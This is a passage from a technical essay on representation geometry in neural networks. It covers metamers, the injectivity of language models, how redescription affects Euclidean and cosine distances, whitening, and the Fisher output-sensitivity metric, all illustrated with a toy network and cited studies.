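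Metamers also sample only part of a class. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference at one layer while keeping a single output unit, such as the one for "cup", close to its original activation. Searching for large pixel differences mainly changed brightness and contrast, while searching at a middle layer changed texture and colour, and searching at a late layer changed viewpoint or the number of objects. For a standard network's late layer, other standard networks recognised 78 per cent of these images but only 31 per cent of the metamers. How well people recognise members of a class may therefore depend heavily on how researchers find them. The search used an image generator trained on natural pictures, which probably made its results look more natural, and it held only one output unit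 steady, whereas a metamer has to match a whole layer. Even that unit's activation fell by 34 per cent on average in the pixel experiments on an adversarially trained network.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that process graphs, such as research papers linked by citations. They kept the links fixed and changed each item's features so that the first-layer activations matched those produced by the original features. With one standard design on the Cora citation data, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals (1 means the same direction), yet 96 per cent of the items kept their labels.

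When they changed the links instead, about a fifth of the labels changed even though the graphs remained almost identical, and they concluded that metamers of this kind do not exist for the two designs they tested. But a failed search cannot establish that none exist. Xu and colleagues themselves note that standard graph networks cannot distinguish certain graphs. For example, six identical items can be joined in a single ring or as two separate triangles. Every item has two identical neighbours in both graphs, so a standard graph network gives every item the same activation at every layer, which puts the two graphs in the same exact class.

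### Why a near match is not a match

Most metamers do not provide this certainty, because two activations can have a correlation close to 1 and still produce different outputs. Suppose an activation has 1,000 numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one of them changes from 1 to 2. The correlation between the old and new activations is about 0.9995. If the changed number acts like h1 in the toy network, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

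Two inputs can get the same label without being exactly the same to the network. A network might give "bear" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.4 for its metamer, with "bear" the top label for both. The output distributions would differ, so anyone who sampled a few answers could tell the inputs apart. A metamer therefore shows that two very different inputs are the same to within some tolerance, which is weaker than showing that they share an exact class.

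If inputs can vary continuously, many different inputs can produce exactly the same output from a layer. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 64 must be insensitive to small changes in at least 936 independent directions around any input where it varies smoothly. But real inputs take only discrete values, so the other inputs that would give exactly the same output may not be ones the network can receive.

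### Language models and classes of one

The inputs to language models are discrete, since a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that, as a result, each exact class at the last position almost always contains only one prompt. The theorem covers transformers with smooth components and a maximum prompt length. If the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, and ordinary gradient descent trains them for any finite number of steps, then with probability one no two prompts have the same activation at the last position.

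To see the idea behind the proof, suppose two prompts have the values 3 and 5, and a layer multiplies them by a weight w. The results are equal only if w is exactly 0, and a randomly chosen w will almost never be exactly 0. A real transformer has billions of weights, but the distance between two prompts' activations is still a smooth function of those weights, and this kind of smooth function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. The proof gives one choice of weights for which the distance is not zero, so the distance is zero only on a set with no volume. Gradient descent cannot map a region that has volume into a set that has none, so training does not make the activations equal either. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

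This is compatible with the fact that transformer components merge inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains why by distinguishing arbitrary inputs from real token sequences. The layers merge points in the continuous space they operate on, but real prompts are scattered points in that space, and two of them almost never land on points that merge.

The tests in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* support the theorem. The researchers made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until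 the activation matched.

The result also helps to interpret an earlier finding about Llama-2-7b. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that probes became worse at reading the current and previous tokens from activations in later layers. This doesn't show that the network merged different inputs, because a probe can miss information that is still there.

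The paper leaves vision transformers as an open problem, and the theorem's assumptions exclude ReLU because it maps every negative input to zero. Prompts that differ only in tokens with identical starting vectors would also collide, meaning they would produce the same activations. Coarse rounding can cause collisions too. Von Strauss recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rounded them afterwards. Rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits made 1,713 pairs of prompts collide. The model never used the rounded numbers, so these collisions indicate how close together the activations are, not which prompts the model treats as the same.

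### Adding a tolerance

If every prompt is alone in its class, we can't use the classes to tell which prompts are similar. Grouping prompts by the network's output instead of its activations probably doesn't help. Llama-3.1-8B turns an activation of 4,096 numbers into probabilities for about 128,000 tokens, and a step that expands its input this much will generally give different outputs for different activations. Useful classes for a language model therefore need a tolerance, which is how much two activations or outputs can differ and still count as the same.

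With a tolerance, classes no longer have to nest across layers. Inputs with identical activations stay identical at later layers, but inputs with similar activations can move apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last, so a tolerance of 0.01 would merge at least one pair at the first layer and none at the last. This is partly because activations get longer with depth. Von Strauss found that the smallest distances stayed roughly stable when divided by the average activation length, so a tolerance that grew in proportion to that length would split far fewer classes.

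Tolerance also raises Goodman's problem with matching patches again, because one input can match a second and the second a third without the first matching the third. Sets of near matches therefore overlap instead of forming separate classes. Counting two inputs as the same only if they match exactly the same other inputs would restore separate classes, but prompts with slightly different neighbours would again count as different.

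The size of the tolerance needs some basis, and the choice affects whether the resulting classes pass the redescription test. Exact classes pass because multiplying part of an activation by ten never makes equal activations unequal. Classes based on a tolerance measured on activations fail, as d-prime with fixed noise did. In the toy network, a tolerance of 1 merges A and C, but multiplying h2 by ten separates them without changing any output.

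A tolerance measured on outputs avoids this. For example, two prompts could count as the same if a reader could not tell them apart from 100 sampled answers. For a language model, those answers should be whole continuations rather than single tokens, because two prompts that both make "Paris" almost certain as the next word could still lead to different text later if only one of them mentions someone called Ann.

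### What classes contribute to a quality space

Each point in a quality space is a discrimination class, a set of inputs that the network treats as the same. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) makes this precise by deriving distances between inputs from distances between their outputs, so that inputs with the same output are at distance zero, and then collapsing each class to a single point. Its companion, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), describes the classes as curves in the input space, with the output changing only when the input moves off its curve.

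Classes also show the grain of the space, or how much inputs can vary before they reach a different point. The viewer of grey patches had a finer grain at the dark end of the scale, where they needed a smaller change of luminance. Metamers suggest that the grain of vision networks is very uneven, since a small change to a photograph can flip the label, while turning the photograph into apparent noise can leave the label unchanged.

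However, classes do not determine how far apart the points are. Suppose a network sorts its inputs into three classes, P, Q and R. The distances from P to Q, Q to R and P to R could be 1, 1 and 2, or they could be 1, 50 and 50. Both arrangements pass the zero-distance test, but Q is halfway between P and R in the first and almost on top of P in the second. A quality space has to specify these relative distances.

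## Does the distance or angle between activations measure similarity for the network?

Discrimination classes don't determine how far apart the points of a quality space lie. The simplest way to set those distances is to use the distances between activations, as Demin and colleagues do. They point out that each layer of a deep network already places its activations in a smooth space, and they measure the similarity of two stimuli by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between their activations at that layer. They also allow other measures, such as the shortest path through a graph if the states are discrete.

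For activations x and y, the Euclidean distance is

d(x, y) = √[ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers at position i in the two lists. In the toy network, A is 0.5 from B and 0.8 from C.

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for activations at right angles. The angle is 11.3 degrees between A and B and 15.9 degrees between A and C.

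Mahalanobis distance judges a difference by how much activations usually vary in that direction:

d(x, y) = √[ (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y) ]

Here S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies over a set of inputs and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, using S amounts to dividing the difference in each number by that number's standard deviation before calculating the Euclidean distance. Suppose h1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 over many inputs and h2 has one of 1. Then A is 1.0 from B but only 0.8 from C, so A's nearest neighbour is C instead of B.

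### Reasons to trust the distances

Neuroscientists already use dissimilarities between activations to compare brains and networks, with a method called representational similarity analysis. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) describes how a researcher makes a table of the dissimilarity between the activations for every pair of inputs, makes another for a second network or a brain, and then calculates the rank correlation between the two tables. Demin and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's finding that the table for a deep vision network closely resembles one made from brain activity, with successive layers matching successive stages of the visual cortex.

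Demin and colleagues also connect the smoothness of these spaces to generalisation. A network usually handles a new input well if the activation resembles the patterns from training. One reason to expect this is that a small change in an activation can change the output by only a limited amount. In the toy network, the score 4h1 − 4 changes by at most four times the distance between two activations, so activations 0.01 apart differ by at most 0.04 in score and at most about 0.01 in the probability of "yes".

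Activations that are very close together must get similar outputs, but activations that are far apart can also get similar outputs, as A and C show. Euclidean distance therefore meets only half of the zero-distance test. It never assigns zero distance to inputs that the network can discriminate, but it often assigns a positive distance to inputs that the network cannot discriminate.

### Redescribing the network

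The redescription test raises a more general problem. Suppose one layer produces an activation h and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Choose any matrix D that has an inverse, replace h with Dh, and replace W with WD⁻¹. The next layer now computes

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

which is what it computed before. Every later activation and every output stays the same, but the distances and angles at the changed layer can be very different. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, concludes from this that cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates and is not an intrinsic property of what a network has learned.

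In the toy network, we can multiply h1 by 10 and reduce its outgoing weight from 4 to 0.4 without changing the probability of "yes" for any input. However, the distance from A to B rises from 0.5 to 5 while the distance from A to C stays at 0.8, so A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C. The nearest neighbour by angle can change too. If we instead multiply h2 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the outputs again stay the same. But the angle between A and B falls from 11.3 to 2.8 degrees and the angle between A and C falls from 15.9 to 2.5, so C again becomes the nearest neighbour.

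The matrix argument assumes that the next step is linear, but most networks apply a nonlinear operation such as ReLU at each layer. The nonlinearity rules out many choices of D but not the rescaling in the toy example, because ReLU of 10z is ten times ReLU of z. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged.

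Some redescriptions are harmless. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, review the main kinds and their effects:

| Change made to every activation | Euclidean distances | Angles |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the numbers | Same | Same |
| Rotating or reflecting | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all the numbers by one factor | All change by that factor | Same |
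| Adding the same list of numbers | Same | Change |
| Multiplying by any invertible matrix | Change | Change |

Even an arbitrary invertible matrix preserves order along a line. If the activation for orange lies on the line between those for red and yellow, it stays between them, and if it lies halfway, it stays halfway. But the matrix can change whether orange is closer to red than to brown, if brown lies off that line. Order along a line is therefore safer to read from activations than comparisons of distance in different directions.

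Cain tested how much the neighbours change in practice. In a small network that classifies images of digits, Cain multiplied the hidden activations by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final weights to compensate. The network made the same predictions for every image, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. About eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same (the average Jaccard similarity between the old and new lists was 0.72). The overlap was almost the same in a network that classifies photographs. With a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37 per cent of the photographs had a new nearest neighbour. Cain changed only one layer of small networks, just before a linear output, where the argument is easiest to apply.

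### Trained networks with the same task and different distances

The same problem can arise when training, rather than a researcher, sets the matrices. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show this in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, using networks with two weight matrices and no nonlinear operations that learned facts such as that a canary can fly. The equations for the learned weights contain an invertible matrix that the task does not determine. Two networks that started from small random weights had different individual neurons after training but nearly identical tables of similarities between hidden activations. Two networks that started from large random weights learned the same mapping from items to properties but had different tables.

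Saxe and colleagues proved that the table of hidden-layer similarities is unique if a network solves the task with the smallest possible weights. In that case, the table of output similarities is the hidden-layer table multiplied by itself. The same distinctions are present in the outputs as in the hidden layer, but strong distinctions become stronger relative to weak ones. For example, two distinctions with strengths of 3 and 1 in the hidden layer have strengths of 9 and 1 in the outputs.

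Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution for networks of this kind. They had enough freedom to pick a solution in which the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They also took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any of the labels it gave to the training images.

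Braun and colleagues also scrambled that network's similarity table using only changes that leave every output unchanged. One such change adds neurons whose outgoing weights are zero. In the toy network, h2 is a neuron of this kind, and it is the only reason A and C are apart.

In language models, some of the freedom disappears because the model must give a probability to many possible tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models in which the probability of output y after input x is proportional to

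exp( f(x) · g(y) )

where f(x) is the final activation for the input, g(y) is a list of numbers that the model has learned for that output, and the dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. If two such models give identical probabilities to every output, and their activations and output lists are varied enough to fill the space, then one model's final activations are an invertible matrix times the other's. This is exactly the freedom in the redescription argument, so identical behaviour does not fix distances or angles.

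Models that behave almost identically can have activations that differ even more. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close, even though no matrix turns one model's activations into the other's. For instance, one image classifier might put its cluster of cats next to its dogs, and another might put its cats next to its trucks. If both give every cat a probability near 1 of being a cat, their probabilities barely reflect this difference. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ordinarily trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar activations, so the mismatch may be smaller in large models.

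Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove a related result for models that generate data, such as images, from a short list of hidden numbers. Two models can generate the same data but have different straight-line distances between their hidden lists. These distances are guaranteed to match only if the surface formed by the generated data is flat. The data do determine another kind of distance, which adds up the changes in the generated output along a path between two hidden lists. Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different starting points and measured distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. The output-based distances varied less across models than the straight-line ones.

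Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommendation models that learn one list of numbers for each user and one for each item, then predict a user's interest by multiplying the lists together. Training usually includes a penalty on large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the lists, training leaves the scale of each position undetermined. One permitted choice of scales makes the cosine similarity between every pair of different items zero. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three permitted scalings of the same model gave very different item similarities.

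### Does training choose the right coordinates?

Steck and colleagues found that a different penalty removes the problem. If it applies to the user lists and the item lists separately, much as weight decay does in deep networks, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. Weight decay penalises the square of every weight, so it favours some coordinates over others. Suppose an input passes through a weight a and then a weight b, and the task requires a × b = 4. The pairs (1, 4), (2, 2) and (0.5, 8) all work, but the sums of their squares are 17, 8 and about 64, so weight decay favours (2, 2). It would also gradually remove h2 from the toy network, because the task does not depend on the weights that produce it. A and C would then have almost the same activation.

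Braun and colleagues found that resistance to noise in the weights also has this effect. The damage from such noise depends on the size of the activations and of the outgoing weights, and linear networks that minimise this damage all have the same similarity table for a given task. Good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs don't have this effect, because both depend only on what the whole network computes.

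These results make it less surprising that different networks, and perhaps brains, have similar tables. But a unique table may not show what the network discriminates. Networks that minimise the size of their weights and networks that minimise the damage from noise in the weights generally have different tables for the same task. In an example with hierarchically organised items, the table of the noise-resistant network follows the hierarchy, while the table of the minimum-weight network mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the raw inputs. Real networks may not reach either solution exactly. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to be less predictable because training often combines several penalties and applies them differently at different layers.

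Another way to fix the coordinates is to train directly on angles. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the problem Steck and colleagues found comes from measuring angles that the training never constrained. Some models, such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, scale every final activation to length 1 before calculating the training error. With enough varied inputs, the only matrices that keep all those lengths at 1 are rotations and reflections, which don't change angles. Bouhsine agrees that scaling the activations to length 1 after ordinary training doesn't help, since the arbitrary scales have already affected the directions. This is a good defence of cosine similarity for the final activations of such models, but it doesn't cover their earlier layers.

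Normalisation layers also constrain the inside of a network. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the typical size of its numbers and then multiplies each number by a learned factor called a gain. A transformer's residual connections carry a running activation, often called the residual stream, and each layer applies RMSNorm when it reads this stream. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) considers rotations and reflections of the residual stream that keep the model in its original form. If no two positions in the stream have the same gains at every layer, the only permitted changes are reordering the numbers and reversing some of their signs. This condition held in all five models whose gains Sweeney checked.

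Sweeney applied random changes of this kind to language models and found that the scores for the next token changed by no more than about 0.0001, which is rounding error. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also explains that any rotation is possible if the researcher merges the gains into neighbouring weights. Reordering, sign changes and rotations all preserve distances and angles, so the redescription argument is much weaker for these models than for the toy network.

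This reply has a limit, because an engineer could store the running activation in stretched coordinates and multiply by the inverse matrix before every normalisation. The program would no longer have the standard form of a transformer, but it would make all the same discriminations. Whether it is the same network under a new description depends on whether a quality space belongs to the mechanism or to the discriminations. Rosenthal's account suggests it belongs to the discriminations, and on that view there is no special reason to prefer the standard form.

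Normalisation also makes some distances irrelevant. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the numbers in an activation. The smallest version of GPT-2 applies LayerNorm every time it reads from its running activation, which has 768 numbers. Adding 5 to all of them would move the activation a Euclidean distance of about 139 without changing any output. With RMSNorm, doubling the final activation doesn't change the output either, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the same output. Cosine similarity correctly treats these two activations as the same, but Euclidean distance does not. Length does matter at earlier layers, because later layers add to the running activation. Adding (1, 0) to both gives (2, 1) and (3, 2), which point in different directions.

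The gains also complicate the use test, because each layer multiplies the same activation by its own gains before using it. A difference that is large for one layer may therefore be small for another. Attention compares activations with dot products, which resemble cosine similarity, but only after multiplying the activations by learned weights. So the network's comparisons don't follow the straight-line distance between the raw activations.

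There is also a reply based on learning. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection from Kornblith and others that training is not indifferent to an invertible matrix, even if the current outputs are. Saxe and colleagues provide a formula that illustrates this. Suppose a linear network learns that one item has a new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. It will then attribute the property to another item with strength

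(h_new item · h_old item) / ‖h_old item‖²

where the old item is the one it learned about. If the activations are (1, 1) for a pine, (1, 0) for an oak and (0, 1) for a rose, then learning that pines have the property extends it to oaks and roses equally, with a strength of 0.5. Now multiply the first number by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3. Everything the network already says about these plants stays the same, but the new property extends to oaks with a strength of 0.9 and to roses with a strength of only 0.1.

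So if "what the network does" includes how it would learn, fewer redescriptions leave that unchanged, and the distances between activations are more meaningful. But on Rosenthal's account, a quality space describes what one perceiver can tell apart at one time, and the two versions of this network tell apart the same things until one of them learns something new.

### When a few directions dominate

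Even if a network's coordinates were fixed, the distances between activations might mostly reflect a few of those coordinates. Activations are usually anisotropic, meaning they spread much more in some directions than in others. In Cain's digit network, the variance was about 36.6 in the widest direction and 0.015 in the narrowest. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported in 2021 that one to three coordinates often dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in language models such as BERT and GPT-2. They also found that these were not the coordinates that mattered most to the models' behaviour.

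If the toy network's activations had a third number, equal to 50 for all three inputs, the angles from A to B and from A to C would fall to 0.6 and 0.9 degrees, and every pair would look almost identical by angle. If the third number were 53 for B and still 50 for A, the distance from A to B would be 3.0 instead of 0.5, whether or not the network used that number.

A large activation can also be important without helping to tell inputs apart. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) describes a few activations, often thousands of times larger than the rest, that appear at certain positions, such as the first token, and stay nearly constant across texts. Setting them to zero ruined the models' performance, but replacing them with their average value made almost no difference. Since performance depended on these activations being large but not on their varying, a similarity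 structure should ignore their size and count only the variation that changes what the model does.

Researchers have several ways to correct for anisotropy. Centring subtracts the average activation from every activation. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, after which the Euclidean distance is the same as the Mahalanobis distance before. Researchers can also simply drop the positions that dominate. Suppose that over many inputs the toy network's average activation is (0.5, 0), that h1 and h2 have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, and that they vary independently. The corrections then have these effects:

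| Correction | Distance A to B | Distance A to C | Angle A to B | Angle A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11.3° | 15.9° |
| Centring | 0.5 | 0.8 | 18.4° | 11.0° |
| Centring and whitening | 1.0 | 0.8 | 18.4° | 15.9° |
| Dropping h1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0° | 0° |
| Dropping h2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0° | 0° |

Without any correction, B is A's nearest neighbour by both distance and angle. Centring makes C the nearest by angle, and whitening makes it the nearest by both. Dropping the positions that vary most is not always right. Here h2 varies twice as much as h1 and has no effect on the output, but in another network the direction that varies most could determine the output.

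Whitening has one real advantage, which is that it passes the redescription test for invertible matrices. If D changes the activations, it also changes their covariance matrix from S to DSDᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

(x − y)ᵀ Dᵀ (DSDᵀ)⁻¹ D (x − y) = (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)

For this reason Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. But the result depends on the inputs used to estimate S. If the researcher used different inputs, on which h2 had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, A would be 1.6 from C rather than 0.8, and B would be the nearest neighbour again, even though the network was the same.

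Whitening with too few inputs places them all at the same distance from each other, which removes the similarity structure. If we estimate S from A, B and C alone, every pair is exactly 2 apart. This happens whenever there are no more inputs than numbers in each activation, provided that no input's activation can be built from the others. Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, so whitening their activations in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation would normally make every pair of colours equally distant. Kornblith's objection to ignoring all invertible matrices, as Klabunde and colleagues describe it, rests partly on this problem.

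Williams and colleagues define a continuous range of corrections from full whitening to centring alone, controlled by a number between 0 and 1. Every setting gives a mathematically valid way to compare networks, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which to use. We could choose the setting that best agrees with human similarity judgements, but the network may discriminate differently from humans.

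Whitening also fails the zero-distance test in the toy network, because it keeps A and C apart. Of the corrections in the table, only dropping h2 brings A and C together while keeping A and B apart. That correction is justified because no output depends on h2, which a researcher can learn only by following the activations through to the output.

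## What distance follows from the effect a state has on the output?

In the toy network, h2 has no effect on the output, so we could drop it without losing any distinction the network makes. In a real network, most directions affect the output to some degree. A more general method is to measure how much a small step in each direction changes the output distribution, and use that amount as the step's length.

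### Fisher information

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The KL divergence between two output distributions is zero only when they are the same. For A and B, which have "yes" probabilities of 0.50 and 0.88, KL(A ‖ B) is 0.43.

Now suppose that the probabilities depend on a number θ, and that θ moves by a small amount δ. Let s(y) be the slope of ln p(y) as θ changes, and s′(y) the slope of s(y). To second order, the divergence between the old and new distributions is

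KL ≈ −δ Σ p(y) s(y) − ½ δ² Σ p(y) s′(y)

The first sum is always zero. Each term p(y) s(y) is the slope of p(y) itself, and because the probabilities always add up to 1, their slopes add up to 0. Taking the slope of that zero sum shows that −Σ p s′ equals Σ p s². This leaves

KL ≈ ½ δ² I, where I = Σ p(y) s(y)²

The quantity I is the Fisher information. With several parameters, it becomes a matrix with entries Σ p sᵢ sⱼ, and δ² I becomes δᵀ I δ.

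The toy network turns the score z = 4h1 − 4 into a probability p. As z changes, the slope of the log-probability is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no", so the Fisher information is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at A, 0.10 at B and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The same change in z is therefore much harder to detect from the output when p is close to 0 or 1.

The square root of δᵀ I δ works as a length, and a reader who sees n sampled outputs discriminates with a d-prime of roughly √n times that length. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 has a length of 0.02, so reaching the d-prime of 1.35 needed for 75 per cent accuracy takes about 4,500 samples, as mentioned earlier.

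KL divergence is only one way to compare distributions, but the choice matters little for small steps. Zhang (2025) points out in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* that a broad family of other divergences leads to the same matrix multiplied by a constant. Chentsov's theorem gives a more basic reason to use this matrix, the Fisher metric. Suppose a network tossed a fair coin after each answer and printed the answer in capitals for heads. The coin carries no information about the activation, so it should not change any distances. The theorem shows that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to an overall scale, that stays the same under all changes of this kind.

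### Carrying the output back to a layer

The Jacobian J_out records how much each output score changes with each number in an activation. A small step δh at the layer changes the scores by J_out δh. If H is the Fisher information for the scores, then

KL ≈ ½ (J_out δh)ᵀ H (J_out δh) = ½ δhᵀ G δh, where G = J_outᵀ H J_out

G is the output-sensitivity metric, and the local length of a step is √(δhᵀ G δh).

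At A, J_out is (4, 0) and H is 0.25, so G's only nonzero entry is the one for h1, which is 4 × 0.25 × 4 = 4. The step from A to B is (0.5, 0), with a local length of √(4 × 0.5²) = 1. The step from A to C is (0, 0.8), with a local length of 0. Since h2 never affects this network's output, every small step along the way from A to C also has zero length, so the distance between them is zero. The zero-distance test requires this result, which neither Euclidean distance nor whitening gave.

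*Concept frustration* (2026) proves the same formula, p(1 − p) g gᵀ, for any network with one hidden layer and a sigmoid output. Here g lists the slopes of the score. A matrix of this form is sensitive to only one direction, so a yes/no network with a thousand numbers in its activation has 999 independent directions that make no difference to the output, at least for very small steps.

Language models have many more possible outputs, and their H has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ everywhere else. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives G for the final layer from this matrix and concludes that two states with nearly identical token distributions are close, however far apart they are in Euclidean distance. Conversely, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Wall* that activations can be close in Euclidean distance and far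 apart in output.

G describes sensitivity at one point, so a zero in G does not always mean that a direction has no effect on the output. If the toy network's score were 4h1 − 4 + (h2 − 1)², G at A would be the same, but C would get a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.5. A distance between states that are not close together has to account for G along the path between them.

### Why redescription does not change the lengths

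Multiplying h1 by 10 and reducing its outgoing weight from 4 to 0.4 changed A's nearest neighbour in Euclidean distance. The same rescaling reduces the nonzero entry of G to 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the step from A to B still has length √(0.04 × 25) = 1.

The general proof is short. Suppose we replace every activation h with φ(h), where φ is any smooth function with a smooth inverse, and change the later layers so that they undo φ first. Let D be the Jacobian of φ at h. A small step δh becomes D δh, and J_out becomes J_out D⁻¹. H stays the same because the output distribution does. The squared length of the step is now

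(D δh)ᵀ (J_out D⁻¹)ᵀ H (J_out D⁻¹) (D δh) = δhᵀ J_outᵀ H J_out δh = δhᵀ G δh

D and D⁻¹ cancel, so every local length stays the same, and so does the total length of any path made of small steps. This holds for nonlinear changes as well as for the invertible matrices that whitening handles. Unlike whitening, this method doesn't need a sample of other inputs, because G at a given activation is computed from the network alone.

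The proof shows that lengths stay the same when the coordinates change, but the individual entries of G can change, and so can its eigenvalues, which measure its sensitivity along its main directions. Zhang warns that a general change of coordinates distorts the eigenvalues. At any single activation, we could even choose coordinates in which G is equally sensitive to every direction that affects the output. G's anisotropy therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

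### Carrying noise back to the input

Vision researchers use a very similar formula for a different purpose, which is to predict which changes to an image an observer can detect. They assume that the response at a layer is the activation plus noise. If J_in is the Jacobian from the input to the layer and S is the covariance matrix of the noise, a small change δx to the input has

d′ = √(δxᵀ J_inᵀ S⁻¹ J_in δx)

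This distance extends the d-prime from the noisy toy network to many dimensions. Here S describes the noise around one activation, whereas the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance describes how activations vary across inputs.

To compare the two constructions, suppose the toy network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes h1 = x1 and h2 = 2 × x2. The noise on each activation has a standard deviation of 0.5, so both diagonal entries of S⁻¹ are 4. We measure the effect of an input on the output by carrying G back to the inputs, as J_inᵀ G J_in.

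| | Noise carried back to the input | Output carried back to the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | J_inᵀ S⁻¹ J_in | J_outᵀ H J_out |
| What the reader sees | A noisy activation | The network's output |
| Where the randomness comes from | Noise that the researcher assumes | The output distribution |
| Length of a 0.1 change in x1, near A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Length of a 0.1 change in x2, near A | 0.4 | 0 |

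Under the noise-based measure, a change in x2 is twice as easy to detect as an equal change in x1, but the network's answers do not depend on x2 at all. The measure would be right for an observer who could read the layer, and it does not account for what the later layers do with the activation.

The best-known test of the noise-based measure on people comes from Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. For a given model and photograph, they looked for the image changes of a fixed size that would be most and least noticeable according to the model. These changes, called eigen-distortions, are the eigenvectors of the matrix with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, people should detect the first distortion at a tenth of the strength needed to detect the second. The matrix for a whole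 image is too large to store, but a computer can still multiply an image by it. Repeatedly multiplying random noise by the matrix turns the noise into the most noticeable distortion.

The researchers then measured human thresholds for these distortions on six photographs. Participants saw the original and the distorted image for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The threshold was the distortion strength at which they chose correctly 75 per cent of the time. A model that resembles human vision should produce a large gap between the two thresholds.

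The early layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, predicted human thresholds better than the deeper ones. People could often easily see the changes that the deeper layers were least sensitive to, much as late-stage metamers look nothing like the originals. The researchers also fitted several models to a database of human ratings of distorted images. On ratings held back from the fitting, a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86, a reweighted VGG16 reached 0.84, and a 12-parameter model of early visual processing reached 0.82. On the eigen-distortions, however, the 12-parameter model predicted human thresholds much better than the other two. Models can therefore make similar predictions about which distorted images look worse but different predictions about which small changes are noticeable.

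Testing every model with its own pair of distortions takes a lot of participants' time. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, instead looked for one pair that best separates a whole set of models. They took the ratio of each model's sensitivities to the two distortions and chose the pair for which the logarithms of these ratios varied most between models.

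Many vision networks score about equally well on global comparisons, which measure similarities among images that are quite different from one another, but the principal distortions showed large local differences between networks. AlexNet, an early image classifier, was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast parts of a picture, while ResNet50, a later design, was more sensitive to changes in smooth areas. This held on average over 100 images and for copies of each network trained from different random starting points. Training the networks on images with altered textures did not remove this division. But with adversarial training, the principal distortions divided the networks by how they were trained rather than by design.

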